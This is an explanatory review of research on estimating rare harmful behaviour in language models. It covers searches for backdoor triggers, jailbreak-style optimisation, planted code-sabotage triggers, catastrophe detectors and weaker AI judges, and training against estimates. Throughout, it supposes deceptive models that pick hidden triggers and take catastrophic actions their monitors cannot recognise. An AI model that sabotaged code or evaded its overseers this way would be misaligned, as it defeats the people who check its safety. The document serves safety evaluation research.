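Irving, Bloom and Korbak described the problem of "eliciting bad contexts" in 2025. A coding agent might behave well in one context but know, in some sense, of a related context in which it would insert a backdoor or ignore a security bug. The researchers want a method that starts from the harmless context and produces the harmful one. UK AISI lists this as an open problem and asks whether Wu and Hilton's results could help solve it.

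The main advantage of this approach is that the result is easy to check. A tester can run the model in the proposed context and see whether it misbehaves, whereas a single run can't confirm a probability of one in a billion. The search would presumably need access to the model's weights or activations, since a model that hides its intentions won't reveal the context. The three researchers think the task may be easier than eliciting latent knowledge because it assumes that people can recognise bad behaviour when they see it.

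They suggest that a developer who relies on one AI system to monitor another could use the method to look for inputs that make the monitor ignore an attack. They also suggest using it with debate, a form of training in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. If the debaters systematically avoid a counterargument that would change who wins, training cannot reward it, but eliciting a bad context could bring it out. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) suggests that such methods might help provide stronger guarantees than debate training alone. Even a search that takes a lot of compute would be practical, because developers could run it occasionally and use what it finds to train classifiers that take less compute.

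Irving, Bloom and Korbak acknowledge that no existing method works. They note that constructing a whole bad context may be harder for a model than knowing that one exists. They don't think this difficulty accounts for most of the problem in practice, and argue that solving only the cases without it would still remove a lot of risk.

RSA-2048 is an extreme example of this difficulty. The model represents the fact that the number has factors, but not the factors themselves, so no analysis of its activations could extract them. The researchers' view seems reasonable for planted backdoors and for unintended failures. It is less convincing for a capable model trying to avoid detection, because choosing a trigger that it cannot produce itself would help it do so. A search that finds nothing also gives the tester no upper limit on the risk.

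### Separating bad contexts from jailbreaks

Even a successful search for a trigger may not distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one, because every model may have some input that leads to a bad output. A commenter on the proposal objected that enough optimisation of the input can make any language model say almost anything. According to research the commenter cited, an attacker who controls the vector for a single input token can dictate about 124 output tokens with a 50 percent success rate. Attacks that have to use real tokens are weaker but still work.

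The researchers had anticipated part of this objection. They thought the idea of a bad context that isn't a jailbreak made sense, but that defining it would be subtle. The commenter suggested focusing on models that keep producing bad outputs after the first one instead of returning to normal, as an AI carrying out a takeover plan would.

One author replied that the problem was real and kept them from knowing how to use adversarial attacks for this purpose. But the author thought a definition based only on outputs was incomplete, since a strong jailbreak could probably also push a model without bad intentions into a long run of bad behaviour. The author wanted to capture the idea that a good model is unlikely to get into that state on non-adversarial inputs.

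The reply makes sense, but it brings back the problem of choosing an input distribution. "Unlikely on inputs that are not adversarial" refers to a probability over some distribution, and the factors of RSA-2048 could one day be an ordinary input. Another commenter suggested restricting the search to text that a language model rates as plausible. That would exclude many jailbreaks that look like gibberish, but it might also exclude the factors, which look like hundreds of random digits.

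### How well current methods find triggers

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tested methods that write natural-sounding text to produce a chosen effect in a model. Their benchmark has 715 tasks:

| Type of task | Number | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 205 | Activate a given internal feature as strongly as possible |
| Stories | 500 | Change one sentence so that the model predicts a different word later |
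| Backdoors | 10 | Find a model's trigger, given only the bad behaviour |

The main method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the jailbreak search that Wu and Hilton adapted. It replaces one token at a time and tries to maximise

f(t) + λ · (1/n) Σ log pᵢ,

where f(t) measures the effect of the text t, n is its length in tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to its i-th token. A larger λ gives more natural text. The researchers also made two new versions. One periodically has GPT-4o rewrite the candidates, while the other keeps the most effective tokens and has a second model fill in the rest.

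All three versions of EPO activated features more strongly than GPT-4o's attempts in at least 97 percent of comparisons. On the stories, GPT-4o beat standard EPO 87.5 percent of the time, although only GPT-4o was given the target word. EPO also took shortcuts. In 8 of the 20 stories that the researchers inspected, it inserted the target word into the sentence. In a story where experts were supposed to find a healthcare plan "rash", it mentioned shingles, which steered the model toward the skin condition.

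The backdoor tasks are closest to the original problem, and the results were poor:

| Trigger | EPO | Greedy Coordinate Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
| News from after July 2023 | 1.1 out of 10 | 0 out of 10 |

The percentages show how often a method recovered the trigger, and the scores in the last row show how closely its texts resembled such headlines. Each result comes from only 50 texts, so EPO's advantage on the one-token password is about one extra success.

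Graham and colleagues think longer passwords are hard to find because the search gets no reward until the whole password is right. One of their passwords was "lovely blooming flower". A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens has about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ combinations of three, and getting two tokens right may score no better than getting none. A 309-digit factor is hard to find for the same reason, and the search space is vastly larger.

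EPO sometimes produced the bad behaviour without finding the trigger. For instance, it made a model answer a science question wrongly by putting a different question in front of it. One text that began with a remark about Japanese women also caused wrong answers, for no apparent reason. These cases illustrate the jailbreak objection, because a tester who saw only the wrong answers could easily think the search had found the trigger.

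The search worked much better with a more informative target. The researchers trained a probe on examples of the audit trigger, then used EPO to find text that activated the probe. The resulting texts made the model answer wrongly nearly 100 percent of the time. This suggests that the main difficulty is finding the right internal target, since a tester who already had examples of the trigger would not need to search for it. Bloom, who worked on both the original proposal and the benchmark, had suggested finding such targets with methods that need no examples, but the backdoor tests did not include this.

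Asking the model may be more promising for planted triggers, given how well the special training in *From Poisoned to Aware* worked. A commenter on the original proposal also suggested asking, but mentioned the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B often cannot recall that B is A. A backdoored model has learned to go from trigger to behaviour, but to name the trigger it must go from behaviour to trigger.

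*ContextBench* is easier than the original problem in other ways. The search starts from a known bad behaviour, and the models are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the password and audit tests, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the model's trigger. Every trigger in the benchmark is also something a person could type, unlike the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody knows.

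## Checking an estimate when the true probability is unknown

Testers can only check an estimate of one in a billion by trying the method behind it on cases where they know the answer. A single run can't confirm the estimate, though it can confirm a trigger that a tester has found. This check of the method is fairly straightforward for frequencies, but much harder for estimates that only aim to match what the model knows.

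### Counting where it is affordable

The simplest check is to compare the estimates a method makes from a limited number of runs with a count from many more runs. Wu and Hilton did this with their small transformers. To guard against tuning their methods to suit the test cases, they developed them on four of the eight input distributions and ran the finished versions on the other four, with similar results. Angell and colleagues took a similar precaution with 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, using their estimates for 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the rest.

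The need for a count also limits which inputs a study can use. Angell and colleagues chose prompts with a fair chance of a bad answer, because ordinary prompts would have produced almost no bad answers to count.

When events are too rare to count, a tester has to assume that the method is as accurate on them as it was on more common ones. The comparison by Parulekar and Liu shows that this assumption can fail. With equal penalties, QLD beat GA-AMLS on the four-layer model's more common tokens but did much worse on the rarest. A tester who could count only the more common tokens would have picked the worse method for the rarest ones.

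Once a developer releases a popular model, its users run it often enough to check even an estimate of one in ten million, but by then the public is already exposed to the risk.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on real traffic by having it continue past conversations with older models. It tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tools, in traffic from its GPT-5 series. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the resulting forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates after release. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a baseline built from challenging prompts. Predicting the direction is much easier than predicting the rate, and the method can only count behaviours common enough to appear in the replayed conversations.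 Agents that use tools are the hardest case, because the replay would have to recreate the files and network services they would find.

Outside testers don't have access to a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) consider whether testers could use public collections of chats instead.

### Pooling many small claims

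Suppose a method gives each of 1,000 behaviours a one-in-a-million probability. If testers run the model a million times for each behaviour, they should see about 1,000 occurrences in total, give or take 30. A total of 500 or 2,000 would show that the estimates are wrong by a factor of two on average.

This takes a billion runs, even with pooling. But if all the behaviours concern the same model and the same inputs, each run can be checked for all 1,000 at once. About 100,000 runs would then produce 100 events, enough to measure the average to within about 10 percent. The error will be larger if several of the behaviours tend to occur in the same run.

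The total can also be right when the individual estimates are wrong. For example, half the behaviours might have a probability of two in a million while the other half never happen. In a million runs, about 570 of the behaviours would then never appear, compared with 370 if every estimate were right, so the individual counts would show the error. In 100,000 runs, the numbers would be 909 and 905, which are too close to tell apart.

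Pooling also tests a method only on the kinds of behaviour in the pool. A method could be well calibrated for 1,000 kinds of accident and still misjudge the probability of a deliberate plan. If it badly underestimated the probability of a single plan, and that plan never occurred during the test, the error would not affect the total.

### Planting a behaviour at a known rate

Researchers can also build a model whose rate of misbehaviour they already know. They might train it to sabotage code whenever the prompt contains a certain three-word phrase, then fill three blanks in each test prompt with words drawn independently from lists of 1,000. The phrase will appear in one prompt in a billion. The model's rate of sabotage is

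Pr[phrase] × Pr[sabotage, given the phrase] + Pr[no phrase] × Pr[sabotage, given no phrase].

Researchers choose how often the phrase appears, and they can measure how often it triggers sabotage by putting it into a hundred prompts. It is harder to measure how often the model commits sabotage without the phrase. If a million runs without the phrase produced no sabotage, that would only show that this rate is below about 3 in a million, which is 3,000 times the planted rate. So researchers know that the true overall rate is at least about one in a billion, but they cannot rule out a higher one. The test can therefore catch a method that underestimates the rate, but it cannot easily catch one that overestimates it.

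The probability of a planted behaviour may also be unusually easy to estimate. Training on examples of one phrase probably creates a fairly simple connection between the phrase and the sabotage, whereas an unintended tendency could have many causes spread through the network.

### What the detector gets wrong

All these counts depend on the accuracy of the catastrophe detector. Suppose a model produces a harmful output once in a million runs, and the detector flags every harmful output but also one in 10,000 harmless ones. In 100 million runs, it will flag 100 harmful outputs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of the flagged cases will be false alarms.

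| False-alarm rate | Flagged outputs in 100 million | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,100 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 200 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 101 | 99% |

A perfect estimate of how often the detector flags an output would be about 101 in a million, roughly 100 times the true rate of harm. If the developer then made the model ten times safer, the estimate would fall only to 100.1 in a million. A tester would need about a billion runs of each version of the model to detect that difference by sampling, compared with 10 million if the detector raised no false alarms.

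The tester could subtract the false alarms, but would need to know their rate very precisely, since a 1 percent error in it would be as large as the entire rate of harm. People could also review the flagged outputs, though they would have to read 10,100 to find the 100 that are harmful. A mechanistic estimate has no outputs to review, so the false alarms stay in the number.

Wu and Hilton suggest avoiding false alarms by defining catastrophe so strictly that a model could not meet the definition by accident. The Alignment Research Center similarly counts an action as catastrophic only if it must never happen. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, while a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not. A strict definition probably helps, but it leaves out most of the harms that developers deal with now, and it may not remove every false alarm. Image classifiers can confidently mislabel a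 picture that somebody has altered slightly, and the Center notes that some harmless actions might fool a catastrophe detector in the same way. If harmless models produce such actions more often than deceptive models slip up in testing, developers cannot use the estimate to distinguish harmless models from deceptive ones.

The opposite error, missing a harmful output, is harder to deal with. The Center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system judge a stronger one. The judge would get more time to think, could run its own experiments, and would flag anything it did not understand, although this caution would also cause more false alarms. If the judge recognises only one catastrophic action in 1,000, the estimate will be 1,000 times too low, but a deceptive model will still get a higher estimate than a harmless one.

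The Center is more worried about catastrophic actions that the judge has no chance of recognising. A deceptive model that knew which actions these were could take them freely, and the estimated rate of catastrophe would stay at zero. Neither better estimation nor more runs would help, because the same judge is used to estimate the rate and to count catastrophes in the runs. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could evade their judges.

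The Center has not made this problem a priority because it thinks it is more likely to fail at estimation than at finding a definition of catastrophe whose probability is worth estimating. Its current idea is to look inside the model for why an action seems harmless. The action might really be harmless, or the model might have chosen it because it would seem harmless. But an analysis that could reliably distinguish these cases would need testing, and people can't label the examples that matter most.

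### Testing an estimate of what the model knows

Comparing an estimate with an observed frequency doesn't test whether the estimate meets the model-relative standard. In the earlier example of prompts that are at once untrue, unnecessary and unkind, an estimate that treats the three properties as independent may use all the information in the model and still be useless as a forecast. Someone who has spent years reading angry letters could guess that the properties go together and get the frequency about right without learning anything about the model.

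A better test would check for information that the estimate left out. One way is to give the estimator and its rivals the same weights, data and amount of computing, then compare their predictions of how often the model will do various things. Suppose the estimator gives each of 100 behaviours a probability of one in 1,000. A rival that uses little computing picks out 50 of them, which turn out to each happen twice in 1,000 runs, while the other 50 never happen. The estimator's probabilities are correct on average, but the rival's success shows that the weights contained information the estimator missed.

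A loss in such a contest is strong evidence against an estimator, but a win only means that none of the rivals found more. If somebody hid a backdoor with cryptography, every contestant might miss it, even though the training process had the information. Giving the contestants a record of the training would make the test more demanding. The contest also needs behaviours that occur often enough to be counted, and rivals must not win through outside knowledge of the world. The Center's estimation contest avoids this last problem because it uses random networks, which contain no such knowledge.

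Another possible test is whether the estimates separate models built to misbehave from harmless ones. Researchers could train 20 models to sabotage code and 20 not to, then have someone who does not know which is which estimate each model's probability of sabotage. This test fits the Center's aim of telling deceptive models from benign ones, and it avoids choosing between the candidate definitions of what a model knows.

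The harmless models would need similar training, for example to answer the same trigger phrase with a joke. Otherwise, the estimator might only be detecting that somebody had tampered with the weights. Planting sabotage at several rates, such as one in 1,000, one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, would also show whether the estimates fall as the true rate falls.

Even if the estimator caught all 20 saboteurs, it could still miss up to about 14 percent of models built in the same way, at 95 percent confidence. We have no such figure for models that became deceptive during ordinary training, because nobody has a collection of them to test. The separation test is probably the more useful of the two for safety, but it checks only whether the estimates are in the right order, so it would not detect that they were all a thousand times too low.

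### Training against an estimate

How much these errors matter depends on how the estimate is used. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi distinguishes between using an estimate as evidence that a model is safe and training the model to reduce it. An estimate used as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, has to be about right for the inputs the model will receive in practice. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds on harm, and recommend combining them with tests on real inputs. An estimate used in training can be far from the true probability, and the inputs need not resemble real ones, but the risk has to fall when the estimate does.

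Wu and Hilton explain that training against an estimate is a more general form of adversarial training. Developers reduce an importance-sampling estimate by training the model to behave well on the harmful examples the search has found, which is essentially adversarial training. If the search finds no examples, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on.

An estimate from activations can still guide training in that case. In the earlier example of Gaussian Logit Difference, the target token was 12 points behind on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, which gave an estimate of 8 in 10 million. The mean and standard deviation depend smoothly on the weights, so gradient descent can change them without an example of the model producing the target. If training reduces the standard deviation to 2, the estimate falls to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton see a similar advantage in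 latent adversarial training, an existing technique that looks for harmful changes to the activations instead of harmful inputs.

Now suppose the same model has a trigger that appears in one input in 100,000 and always produces the target. The true probability is then at least one in 100,000. These inputs are too rare to change the mean or the standard deviation much, so training can reduce the estimate without affecting the trigger. The estimate falls by a factor of 800, from about 13 times too low to about 10,000 times too low, while the risk stays practically the same.

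This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people try to optimise it. Training makes an estimator's flaws more serious because it favours any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that exploit a flaw. For example, an estimator that treats a model's checks as independent will give a lower estimate if the model replaces one check with 20 that always agree, even though the model would misbehave as often as before. Wu and Hilton report that adversarial training against one kind of search generally gives weak protection against others. Training against one kind of estimate may have the same weakness.

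Choosing the inputs is another difficulty. Matolcsi doubts that an attacker could find the input distributions that the Center's version of adversarial training needs. Every input would have to be realistic, and the attacker would have to suspect that the model might misbehave on some of them without being able to identify one. For a trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048, he expects the estimate to be so small that its effect on training would be lost in the noise.

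A developer who has trained a model against an estimate should not then present that estimate as evidence of safety. An estimate from a second estimator not used in training would be better evidence. If only the first estimate fell, that would be a warning that training may have lowered the estimate without making the behaviour rarer. Two estimators can still make the same error, especially if both assume independence or use the same detector.

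Planted triggers allow a more direct test. Researchers could plant a trigger for sabotage in a model, train it to reduce the estimate without ever showing it the trigger, and then insert the trigger into a hundred prompts. If the model still sabotages as often as before, the training has lowered the estimate without removing the danger. The test takes only a hundred runs, however rare the trigger is in ordinary use.
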